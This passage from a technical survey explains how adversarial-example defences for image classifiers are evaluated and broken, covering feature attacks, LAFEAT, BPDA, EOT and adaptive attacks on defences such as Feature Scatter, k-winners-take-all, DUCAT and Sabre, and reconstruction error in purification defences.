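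Features from an earlier layer still pass through several more layers, which may shrink or enlarge any change to them. An attacker can find out which happens only by running the complete network.

### The Feature Scatter case

The best-known success of Feature Attack was against a defence that also uses features. Zhang and Wang (2019) proposed this defence in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* to avoid label leaking. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker uses the correct label to compute each change to the input, and the network can sometimes learn to infer the label from the change.

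The method often called Feature Scatter computes its changes to training images without using labels. It alters a batch of images so that their features, as a group, move as far as possible from those of the clean batch. It measures the distance between the groups as an optimal transport distance, pairing clean and altered images so that the total cosine distance between their features is as small as possible. An altered image whose features move towards those of another clean image in the batch therefore adds little to the total. The network then trains on the altered images, using softened versions of the correct labels.

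Zhang and Wang reported that Feature Scatter had a clean accuracy of 90.0% on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8, its robust accuracy was 70.5% under PGD with 20 steps and 68.6% with 100 steps. A network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.9% and 44.8% in the same tests. When Zhang and Wang replaced the attack's cross-entropy loss with a margin loss, which compares the correct class's logit with the largest wrong one, 100 steps lowered Feature Scatter's accuracy to 60.6%.

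NeurIPS (2019) published the reports of the paper's three reviewers. All three noticed that a transfer attack seemed to do better than a white-box attack, which is a sign of gradient masking. Zhang and Wang replied that they had entered white-box figures in the transfer table by mistake. In the final paper, accuracy under transfer attacks from an undefended network was about 89%, and two reviewers raised their scores.

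The correction removed one warning sign but gave little evidence that the gradients were sound. As the first reviewer had pointed out, transfer attacks are very weak against most adversarially trained networks, so high accuracy was to be expected with or without gradient masking. The second reviewer still wanted stronger attacks that use no gradients. The third objected that, for random restarts, Zhang and Wang had reported the worst of five complete runs instead of the worst result for each image, which can make a defence look more robust than it is.

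Another sign remained in the published figures. The first reviewer noted that PGD with cross-entropy and PGD with a margin loss normally reach similar values after 100 steps, but here they differed by 8 points. On CIFAR-100, the gap was almost 16 points (46.2% under cross-entropy and 30.6% under the margin loss). On a dataset of photographed house numbers, increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%, so the 20-step attack had stopped too early.

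Dong and colleagues later ran Feature Attack on the published Feature Scatter network and on the network released by Mądry and colleagues. The figures are percentages at a budget of 8/255, and the last row counts an image as robust only if it survived every attack in their study:

| Attack | Feature Scatter | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.98 | 87.25 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 70.85 | 45.88 |
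| PGD, 100 steps | 68.81 | 45.33 |
| PGD with a margin loss, 30 steps | 58.46 | 46.67 |
| Feature Attack | 37.45 | 46.01 |
| Worst case per image | 37.40 | 44.89 |

Feature Scatter is 25 points ahead under PGD with 20 steps but more than 7 points behind in the worst case. On this network, Feature Attack broke nearly every test image that any of the attacks broke. All the others together added only about 5 images out of 10,000 (0.05%).

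AutoAttack gives almost the same result as Feature Attack. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) lists a robust accuracy of about 36.6% under AutoAttack for a Feature Scatter network with the same clean accuracy. This upper bound is tighter than Feature Attack's by less than a percentage point. AutoAttack used only the output scores, so an attack that ignores hidden layers could also find the adversarial examples.

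Feature Attack differs from the PGD runs in its loss, but it also aims at particular images from other classes and makes 200 attempts. Dong and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so it is hard to say how much the features themselves contributed. Targeted attacks on the logits, such as AutoAttack's targeted APGD, also aim at other classes. A fair test of the feature loss would give PGD the same number of attempts and a list of target classes.

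Feature Attack was less effective on other networks. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, it left slightly higher accuracy than PGD, as the table shows. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, it left 33.95% accuracy, compared with 25.40% under PGD with 100 steps. The likely reason is that 200 random targets cover the classes of CIFAR-100 too thinly. They provide about 22 images for each of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only about two for each of the 99 wrong classes on CIFAR-100, where on average about 13 classes get none. Testing with Feature Attack alone would have overestimated the CIFAR-100 network's robust accuracy by at least 8 points.

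### LAFEAT

Matching needs target images, and displacement has no direction. Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT*, avoid both problems by training small classifiers on the hidden layers. Their basic version, which they call LPGD, attacks one layer at a time:

1. The attacker leaves the defended network as it is and attaches a small classifier to one hidden layer.
2. The attacker trains this classifier to predict the correct label from that layer's features.
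3. PGD changes the image to raise the small classifier's loss, without using the network's own output.
4. The attacker gives the altered image to the complete network and checks the label.

The attack uses the small classifier to identify which feature changes affect the label. In the three-feature example, the classifier would learn to compare the first two features, so its loss would favour a change like C over one like B.

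In one test on an undefended network, Yu and colleagues attacked the 17th convolutional layer and compared the features of clean and altered images throughout the network. The differences grew in deeper layers, and the final label was wrong. They then ran LPGD with 100 steps on seven published defences, including Feature Scatter. Adversarial examples computed on an early layer often fooled the whole network, even where ordinary PGD on the output had little success.

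The full LAFEAT attack combines hidden-layer classifiers with momentum, a replacement for the cross-entropy loss, a shrinking step size and several target classes. Yu and colleagues, who designed it, report from their own comparisons that it was stronger than the best existing attacks against a wide range of defences and needed much less computation. It also matched the leading attack on a public CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a defence called TRADES, they report. Several of the added techniques also help attacks that use only the logits, so LAFEAT's overall results don't show how much the hidden layers alone contribute.

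Yu and colleagues suspect that PGD failed on these defences because it treats the network as a single function from image to output. AutoAttack treats it in the same way, however, and does much better than PGD. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* covers four of the seven defences, again with CIFAR-10 figures in percentages:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Reported by the designers | PGD | AutoAttack |
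|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scatter | 89.98 | 60.60 | 54.63 | 36.62 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.70 | 66.72 | 36.45 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51 | 57.23 | 56.04 | 34.22 |
| Manifold regularisation | 90.84 | 77.68 | 52.77 | 1.35 |

Attacking the output with a better loss, step size and choice of target found most of the adversarial examples that PGD missed on these four networks, so PGD's failure is not enough to show that an attacker needs hidden features. Attacking hidden features can still be worthwhile, because it may succeed on a few more images or on the same images in fewer steps.

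### Defences that act on features, and encoders without labels

Attacking features makes more sense when the defence acts on them directly. Feature-level stochastic smoothing, for example, randomly varies a network's features, combines the predictions and rejects images on which its confidence is low. An attacker can alter an image so that its features match a target or move away from their original values, averaging the gradients over several random draws.

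The robust accuracies above count every test image, so they are not comparable with accuracy on accepted images alone. If a defence rejects 30 of 100 attacked images and labels 49 of the other 70 correctly, its accuracy is 70% on the accepted images but 49% on all 100.

Some networks, such as vision encoders, have no labels to attack. A vision encoder turns an image into features and passes them to another system, such as a language model that answers questions about the picture. *VEAttack* (2025) attacks only the encoder, by changing the image so that its features move away from those of the clean image. The attacker does not need to know the user's question or the correct answer. The attack's success still has to be measured by the language model's answers, because a large change in the features may preserve the information needed to answer a particular question.

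### Fixed or adaptive

A feature attack can be adaptive or non-adaptive. An attack is adaptive if someone chose the method after studying how the particular defence works. Using hidden features does not by itself make an attack adaptive, since all white-box attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack, use the defended network's weights.

Dong and colleagues kept Feature Attack fixed, using the same layer, loss, number of steps and number of targets on every network. LAFEAT is less obviously fixed because it trains new classifiers for each network. But if the training procedure and settings stay the same, it is still a fixed attack that adapts to each network, much as APGD sets its own step size.

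Toolbox versions leave more choices to the tester. An example notebook, *attack feature adversaries pytorch.ipynb*, runs a matching attack on layer 7 with a budget of 35/255, a step size of 1/255 and 100 steps. The tester could use these values against every defence. But if the tester learns that a defence adds noise after layer 7, and so attacks layer 6 or averages gradients over the noise, the same code becomes part of an adaptive attack.

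An adaptive attack can still be weak, as the feature attack used to evaluate a defence called MIMIR was. A badly chosen layer or distance can steer the search towards changes like A and B, which move the features a long way without changing the predicted label.

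## How an adaptive attack is built for one defence

Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive if it is built after the defence is complete, uses knowledge of how that defence works, and is restricted only by the threat model. If the designers later change the defence, the new version needs a new attack. Athalye and colleagues compare evaluating a defence with an adaptive attack to evaluating a finished model on its test data. They also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust.

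"Adaptive" has other meanings in this field. APGD and FAB adapt their step sizes, AutoAttack takes the best result of its four components for each image, and some defences adjust the network or the image for each input. None of these involves a person studying a defence and changing the attack to suit it.

### From reading the defence to a working attack

Most papers that break a defence show only the attack that finally worked. Tramèr and colleagues also recorded their failed attempts and the guesses behind them. Their procedure is roughly this:

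1. Read the paper and then the code. The code shows what the defence actually computes, which can be more useful than the theory behind it.
2. Find the part that stops ordinary attacks. One of the thirteen defences they studied applied log(exp(y)) to its outputs. Mathematically this returns y unchanged, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable, and removing it broke the defence.
3. Choose a loss that is high only when the defence really fails.
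4. Get useful gradients through the complete defence, or use an attack that needs none.
5. Run the simplest version, usually plain PGD on the new loss, and add complications only if it fails.
6. Check the result with more steps, more restarts and a larger budget, then return to step 2 with whatever the attempt revealed.

A successful attack needs checking as well as a failed one. One of the thirteen defences classified each image with three networks and ten random samples per class. After a few thousand random changes to each image, the defence's accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 50%. Tramèr and colleagues then submitted unaltered images several times in a row and found that the defence mislabelled them 5% to 10% of the time, so the random changes had mattered little. An attacker could submit the same image until the defence made a mistake, and the designers could prevent this by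 drawing more samples, though this would slow its predictions. Tramèr and colleagues therefore looked for adversarial examples that worked more consistently.

### Choosing a loss that matches failure

PGD raises a loss, but a higher loss does not always bring the attacker closer to success. A detector called The Odds are Odd shows why. It measures the lead of the predicted class's logit over the others, adds random noise to the image many times, and measures the average lead again. If noise reduces the lead by more than a set threshold, the detector rejects the image. The following numbers are invented, with a threshold of 1:

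| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | Accept |
| Adversarial example from PGD | 20.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | Reject |
| Adversarial example with the smallest possible change | 0.1 | −3.0 | 3.1 | Reject |
| Adversarial example that imitates a clean photograph | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 | Accept |

An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label back. PGD instead makes the network far more confident in the wrong label than it is on clean images, and the detector flags this. Even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy would therefore produce images that the detector rejects. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent.

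They replaced it with a loss that describes what the attacker needs. For each image x, they chose a clean image t from another class and used PGD to

minimise |z(x′) − z(t)|² over all images x′ within the perturbation budget,

where z stands for the logits. This is the matching attack of the previous section, applied to the last layer. An altered image with the logits of an ordinary dog photograph gets the label "dog" with an ordinary amount of confidence.

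The detector's designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The matching attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the altered images with one source of noise and 10% with ten sources. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the gradients of the matching loss over the random noise, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some clean images. The designers had also averaged gradients, but they used the ordinary PGD loss and had little success. Tramèr and colleagues expect matching to work poorly if the classifier behind the detector is adversarially trained, because its logits are harder to move that far.

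### BPDA: replacing a gradient that is missing

Suppose a defence first processes the image with a function g and then classifies the result with a network f. By the chain rule,

gradient of the loss at x = (derivative of g at x) × (gradient of the loss at g(x)).

If a defence g rounds colour values before they reach the classifier, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so by the chain rule the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image is zero there too. For example, a defence that rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 10 changes 132 to 130. If the classifier's loss has a gradient of +0.3 at 130, the gradient at 132 is 0 × 0.3 = 0, and PGD leaves the value unchanged.

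BPDA, or backward pass differentiable approximation, uses the fact that g(x) is close to x. The function that returns x unchanged has a derivative of 1, so the attacker uses 1 in place of the derivative of g:

gradient of the loss at x ≈ 1 × (gradient of the loss at g(x)).

The estimate for the value of 132 is now +0.3, and PGD raises it. Nothing happens to the loss until the value reaches 135, where the defence starts rounding it to 140. If the estimate was right, the loss is higher there. One step of the attack looks like this:

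```
r = g(x)                            the defence's real processing
loss = L(f(r), y)                   computed from the processed image
G = gradient of loss at r
new x = Project(x + α · sign(G))    treats the derivative of g as 1
```

The attacker can do the same for a component in the middle of the network by finding a smooth function h that gives similar outputs. The attacker uses the real component to compute the network's output (the forward pass) and the derivative of h only to compute gradients (the backward pass). When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack worked much less well against one defence and not at all against another, because it was searching for adversarial examples on a different network. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong at every step, so it often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

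They used this method on thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels and a scale from 0 to 1, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A value of 0.67 gives the same row, so small changes have no effect on the network and the gradient is zero. For the entry at level k, Athalye and colleagues used the smooth replacement

h(x) = the larger of x − k/10 and 0,

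which rises steadily once x passes that level.

Thermometer encoding's designers tested it with their own attack, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at half that budget and to zero at the full budget. The designers also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA lowered this to 30%, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone. The designers' attack was too weak for training as well as testing, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one.

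### EOT: averaging over a random defence

A random defence has a different gradient each time it runs. Suppose that, for one colour value, four runs give gradients of +0.6, −0.4, +0.5 and +0.1. An attacker who happens to see only the second would move the wrong way. What matters is the average loss over all the random draws r that the defence might make:

average loss = sum over all r of (probability of r) × (loss with draw r).

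The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

gradient of the average loss = average of the gradients ≈ (G₁ + … + Gₙ)/n,

where G₁ to Gₙ are gradients from n separate draws. In the example, this is +0.2, and the attacker raises the value. This is expectation over transformation, or EOT. One step looks like this:

```
total = 0
repeat n times:
    r = a new random draw
    total = total + gradient of L(f_r(x), y) at x
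new x = Project(x + α · sign(total / n))
```

One ImageNet defence resized each image at random and placed it at a random position inside a slightly larger frame. This gave about 12,500 combinations of size and position, and the designers wrote that attacking many more of them than they had tried would be "computationally impossible". Their best attack used a small fixed set of combinations and left 32.8% accuracy on images the classifier had originally labelled correctly. Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at every step of their attack, and accuracy fell to zero at a perturbation budget of 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the defence mislabelled the image ten times out of ten.

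Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, switches off some of a network's internal outputs at random. Its designers had tested it with one gradient step and one random draw. Athalye and colleagues first had to repair a calculation that produced enormous gradients because it divided by numbers close to zero. Their attack then used ten draws per step and lowered the network's accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031.

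An attacker can combine BPDA and EOT. Several image-processing defences for ImageNet were both randomised and impossible to differentiate. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA for the gradients and EOT for the randomness, and accuracy fell from more than 60% to zero.

### Nine defences from 2018

These were among the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined from one conference. The accuracy figures come from different datasets and budgets, so they don't rank the defences:

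| Defence | Obstacle for ordinary attacks | What Athalye and colleagues did | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Gradients of zero | BPDA | 0% |
| Image transformations | Missing and random gradients | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | A detector | Used high-confidence adversarial examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random gradients | EOT | 0% |
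| Random resizing and padding | Random gradients | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A very long computation | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | An optimisation loop | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | PGD | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | Standard attacks | 15% |

The detector missed adversarial examples that Athalye and colleagues computed on the classifier alone, without adapting the attack to the detector.

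Defense-GAN was the one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partly. Before classifying a handwritten digit, it searches for the most similar image that a generative network can produce. Computing gradients through this search is difficult, so Athalye and colleagues searched among the generative network's own images instead, a method they call reparameterisation. They found adversarial examples that a perfect search would have returned unchanged, but the defence's imperfect search altered them. A second attack, with BPDA, succeeded on 45% of the images. Part of the defence's remaining accuracy therefore depended on errors in its search.

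### Thirteen defences from 2020

By 2020, designers had largely accepted that they should test their defences against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by the time of their study. To find out whether these tests were good enough, they chose thirteen defences that each illustrated a different idea, all from three leading conferences, and reported on every one whatever the outcome.

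The adaptive attacks got past all thirteen defences. In most cases they lowered accuracy to that of the same network without the defence, so these defences added no robustness. The designers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. A common mistake was to take an attack that had broken an earlier defence and run it on the new one without changing it. They found six recurring themes in their own attacks:

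| Theme | Number of defences |
|---|---|
| Attack the complete defence, including any processing of the image | 7 |
| Concentrate on the one or two components that matter | 6 |
| Switch to a simpler goal, such as a target class or matching features | 6 |
| Use a loss that rises only when the attack gets stronger | 5 |
| Try different ways of optimising the loss, including without gradients | 5 |
| Use a strong attack when combining a defence with adversarial training | 3 |

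The advice to attack the complete defence is compatible with the advice to concentrate on a few components. A processing step such as noise removal changes every image the classifier receives, so an attack that ignores it optimises against the wrong function. But if a defence adds four scores together, the attacker may need to change only one of them, and including the other three in the loss makes it harder to optimise.

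No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, a claim that later researchers have tested. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own adaptive attacks, and it is easier to find out why a simple attack fails.

### k-winners-take-all in full

The defence with jumping predictions from earlier sections is called k-winners-take-all, because it keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer. Take a layer with four outputs and k = 2, and suppose that the correct class's lead is the third output minus the fourth:

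| | Layer's outputs | After keeping the largest two | Lead of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 3.00, 1.20, 2.00, 1.99 | 3.00, 0, 2.00, 0 | 2.00 |
| Slightly altered image | 3.00, 1.20, 1.99, 2.00 | 3.00, 0, 0, 2.00 | −2.00 |

When two outputs change by 0.01, the lead falls by 4, which is enough to change the label. The gradient at the original image gives a predicted fall of only 0.01, because it is calculated as if the same two outputs will remain the largest.

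A real network has thousands of such outputs in many layers. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the lead along a random direction and found that it stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again, all within 0.1% of the colour range. When they ran PGD with 400 steps instead of the designers' 40, the loss fluctuated wildly and any successes seemed to be due to luck.

The designers had also used transfer attacks, which they considered the strongest attacks that don't use gradients. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Such attacks can therefore rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less, and the designers claimed 50.0% for one network. Tramèr and colleagues wanted attacks that query the defended network directly.

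Their solution was to look at the loss over a wider area. An attacker can estimate a slope by comparing the loss at two separated points, a method called finite differences. In the earlier example, the loss was 0.1 for an increase of 0 to 2, 0.4 for 3 to 5, and 2.6 from 6 upwards. The gradient at an increase of 4 is zero, but the loss is 2.6 at 7 and 0.1 at 1, so the estimated slope is (2.6 − 0.1)/6, or about 0.42. Because this slope is positive, the attacker knows to raise the value.

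With thousands of colour values, the attacker adds random noise δ to the whole image and compares the loss at x + δ with the loss at x − δ. Averaged over many draws, this gives

estimated gradient ≈ average of [L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)] · δ / (2σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If adding δ raises the loss more than subtracting it does, the estimate moves towards δ.

Tramèr and colleagues explain their attack in terms of finite differences, but the formula they print averages the network's gradients at the noisy points. The two methods give different results on this defence. In the example with one colour value, the gradient is zero on every flat stretch, so the average is zero however many points the attacker samples. Finite differences detect the jumps because they compare losses. The estimate above follows the explanation, not the printed formula.

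The attack drew 20,000 random changes per step, with a standard deviation equal to the budget of 8/255, and ran for 100 steps, a total of two million evaluations per image. It reduced accuracy from the designers' 13.1% to zero on a normally trained network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% on an adversarially trained one. Adding the defence had therefore made adversarial training much less effective.

AutoAttack's figure of 18.50% comes from another network with the same defence, as Croce and Hein list it. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255:

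| Network | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Designers' tests | 52.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| DenseNet-121 | Square Attack, 10 restarts of 10,000 queries, 500 images | 8.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | Square Attack, 30 restarts | 7.40% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | Designers' tests | 50.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | Attack by Tramèr and colleagues | 0.16% |

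The 18.50% and 7.40% figures are directly comparable, so AutoAttack's estimate was at least 11 points too high. Comparing 18.50% with 0.16% is less exact because the networks differ, and part of that gap may not be due to the attacks.

Croce and colleagues call the run with 30 restarts a simple adaptive attack, because they chose it after seeing AutoAttack's results on this defence.

### Dummy classes: the right gradients and the wrong goal

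A defence can also make AutoAttack's results misleading by changing which outputs count as correct. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined a defence called DUCAT, which adds a "dummy" class for every original class, so a CIFAR-10 network has twenty outputs instead of ten. The network is trained to label clean images of cats "cat" and adversarially altered ones "dummy cat". When the network is in use, the defence converts "dummy cat" back to "cat".

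| | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Dummy dog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Cat |
| After an ordinary attack | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | Cat |
| After a successful attack | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | Dog |

An ordinary attack tries to give any other output a larger logit than "cat". The easiest logit to raise is that of "dummy cat", since the network learned to assign altered cat images to that class. The attack then meets its objective, but the final label is still correct. To succeed, the attacker has to raise another class's logit above those of both "cat" and "dummy cat".

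DAWA changes the loss accordingly:

loss = α · (cross-entropy for the correct class) + (1 − α) · (cross-entropy for its dummy class),

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (correct class's logit − dummy class's logit))).

The weight α shifts the attack towards whichever of the two logits is larger. With c = 2, close to the best value in one of the experiments, α is about 0.998 for the clean image in the table and about 0.0003 after the ordinary attack. DAWA then acts almost entirely to lower the "dummy cat" logit. DAWA also divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, which prevents the vanishing gradients described earlier.

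Yu and colleagues combined DUCAT with three kinds of adversarial training. The longer version of DAWA uses 1,000 steps and also tries particular target classes. The budget is 8/255, and the figures are percentages:

| Dataset and training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 88.81 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10, consistency training | 89.51 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |
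| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 70.71 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |
| CIFAR-100, consistency training | 72.29 | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.73 | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 |

On CIFAR-10, DAWA reverses AutoAttack's ranking of the three networks by robust accuracy, moving the PGD-trained network from first to last. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different figures for this network, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer DAWA, but the gap is about 30 points in both cases.

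The change of goal explains most of the improvement. Yu and colleagues ran another cross-entropy attack on the same network, with the same rescaled logits, number of steps, step sizes and momentum, but aimed it only at the correct class. That attack left 65.14% accuracy. DAWA left 32.01%, and it passed AutoAttack's result after three steps.

A tester could also give AutoAttack the right goal by replacing each pair of outputs with the larger of the two. AutoAttack would then receive ten logits whose order matches the defence's real predictions. This would still be an adaptive step, since the tester has to understand the dummy classes to know it is needed.

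### Sabre and the meaning of "adaptive"

Sabre, a defence accepted at a leading computer security conference in 2024, filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers claimed that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre, compared with 29% against earlier defences, and that adaptive attacks did hardly any better than weak ones.

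Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that Sabre's developers had not run an adaptive attack. The evidence they had offered was that AutoAttack succeeded no more often than PGD. They replied that they took "adaptive" to mean choosing the most suitable of several attacks for each image, and that they had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. Taking the worst case for each image is good practice, but the test is still fixed unless some of the attacks are designed for the defence.

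Sabre's published results contained warning signs. Its accuracy was about 93% even when an attacker could change each pixel by half the colour range, which is enough to turn every image grey. On a dataset of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under a 20-step PGD attack. The designers replied that Sabre also removes noise from clean inputs, and filters more strongly when there is more noise.

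Carlini found the cause in the code and broke Sabre with a change to a single line. The designers then revised the defence three times, and he broke each new version:

| Version | What misled PGD | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The tests used BPDA although the real gradient was better | Removed BPDA | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Added BPDA for the rounding | 0% |
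| Third | Rounding to eight levels gave gradients of zero | Left out the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Moved in the opposite direction | 4% |

For the second version, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 network himself, using the designers' code. The attack on the third version put the rounding back before measuring accuracy, so the altered images had to fool the real defence. For the fourth version, Carlini sent the designers his adversarial examples, but they did not confirm the result.

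BPDA hid the weakness in the original version of the defence but exposed it in the second version. It replaces one gradient with another, which helps the attack only if the replacement is better. A tester who uses BPDA just because other papers do can make the attack weaker.

The designers also argued that their threat model covered only gradient-based attacks, so gradient-free attacks and random noise were outside it. Carlini answered that an attacker who can compute gradients does not have to use them.

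Carlini also points out that the phrase "adaptive attack" never appears in Croce and Hein's paper, and that AutoAttack's designers regard AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. For RobustBench, Croce and colleagues run additional adaptive attacks themselves when AutoAttack flags its result as possibly unreliable.

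## What reconstruction error measures when a defence restores the image

Sabre and other purification defences produce an image before they produce a label, so testers can measure how far that image is from the clean image. Papers call this distance the reconstruction error, but they also use the term for the distance between the defence's output and the attacked image.

### Restoration error and self-reconstruction error

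Write x for the clean image, x′ for the attacked image and r(x′) for the image that the defence produces from x′. Then

restoration error = ‖r(x′) − x‖

self-reconstruction error = ‖r(x′) − x′‖

where the double bars stand for a distance, usually the Euclidean distance or the closely related mean squared error. Suppose that one colour value is 120 in the clean image and that an attacker raises it to 128:

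| Defence's output | Restoration error | Self-reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 8 |
| 124 | 4 | 4 |
| 128 | 8 | 0 |
| 150 | 30 | 22 |

If an attack changes a pixel from 120 to 128, a defence that outputs 120 undoes the attack completely but has a self-reconstruction error of 8, the size of the attacker's change. The error would be zero if the defence output 128, which leaves the attack in place. A low self-reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that a defence has restored anything.

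A defence in use has only the image it receives, so it can compute the self-reconstruction error but not the restoration error. Detectors reject an image if its self-reconstruction error is too large, because a network that has learned to reconstruct ordinary images often does worse on attacked ones. A tester also has the clean image and can compute both errors.

To defeat a restorer, an attacker must make it output an image that the classifier mislabels, so the restoration error (the difference between the output and the clean image) must be large enough to change the label. To get past a detector, however, the attacker must keep the self-reconstruction error small.

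By the triangle inequality, the defence's error measured against the attacked image x′ and its error measured against the clean image x differ by at most ‖x′ − x‖, the size of the attacker's change. With a budget of 8/255, if the defence's output differs from the attacked image by a typical 40 levels per colour value, it differs from the clean image by between 32 and 48. The distinction matters most when the errors are about as small as the budget. On an unattacked image, x′ equals x and the two errors are the same.

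### How restoration error relates to accuracy

Let M(z) be the correct class's logit minus the largest wrong logit when the classifier receives image z. The classifier is right when M(z) is positive. Suppose that it labels the clean image correctly with a margin M(x) = m, and that the margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Then

M(r(x′)) ≥ m − L · ‖r(x′) − x‖.

The right-hand side is positive when the restoration error is below m/L, so the label cannot change. Above m/L, the label may or may not change.

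For example, suppose the clean image consists of two numbers, (0.5, 0), and the classifier's output depends only on the sign of the first. The margin is then the first number, so m is 0.5, L is 1 and m/L is 0.5.

| Defence's output | Restoration error | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 0.3 | 0.2 | Right, as the bound guarantees |
| (0.5, 2) | 2 | 0.5 | Right |
| (−0.1, 0) | 0.6 | −0.1 | Wrong |

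The output (0.5, 2) has more than three times the error of (−0.1, 0) and still gets the right label, because all of its error is in a number that the classifier does not use.

On real networks, the guarantee covers only very small reconstruction errors, because L has to hold in every direction, including the one an attacker would choose. If an adversarial example exists at distance d from the clean image, the margin falls from m to zero or less within that distance, so m/L is at most d. For a classifier that attacks can break at 4/255, the bound guarantees the label only if the defence restores every colour value to within 4 levels of the original.

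Practical restorers are much less exact than that. You, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Pretrained Features*, trained a network to remove heavy random noise from ImageNet photographs and used it in a defence called De³. The defence adds noise to each incoming image, which drowns out the attacker's much smaller change, and then removes the noise. They also tested a version that hides 75% of the image and reconstructs it with a network trained to fill in hidden patches.

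They measured reconstruction quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 20 · log₁₀(255/e) for a root-mean-square error of e levels per colour value. A higher PSNR means a closer reconstruction. The table converts PSNR back into e. Accuracies are percentages, and AutoAttack had a budget of 4/255.

| Defence | PSNR | Typical error, in levels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
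|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 82.58 | 0.00 |
| De³, noise of 70 levels | 27.43 | 11 | 78.68 | 23.24 |
| De³, noise of 140 levels | 24.9 | 15 | 70.69 | 33.70 |
| 75% of the image hidden | 20.88 | 23 | 44.96 | 2.58 |

Clean accuracy falls steadily as reconstruction error grows. Robust accuracy rises, peaks at an error of about 15 levels and then collapses. Losing some detail helps robust accuracy because it removes the attacker's change, but losing too much also removes detail the classifier uses.

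De³ typically changes each colour value by 11 levels or more, whereas the attacker may change it by up to 4. De³ still raises accuracy from zero to 23%, because the attacker chooses changes that alter the label, while De³'s errors are mostly in directions that affect the classifier less.

You et al. measured PSNR on unattacked images, so the errors in the table are not restoration errors under AutoAttack. They used AutoAttack's "rand" version, and stronger noise makes its averaged gradients less reliable. In the comparison between the two noise levels, part of the lead at 140 levels may therefore come from a weaker attack.

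### Attacking the distance instead of the label

If a larger reconstruction error reliably meant lower accuracy, an attacker could ignore the classifier and make the defence distort the image as much as possible. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tried this on image compressors in *Keep It Real*. A compressor stores an image in fewer bits and rebuilds an approximation from them. Used as a defence, it may discard the attacker's change along with other fine detail.

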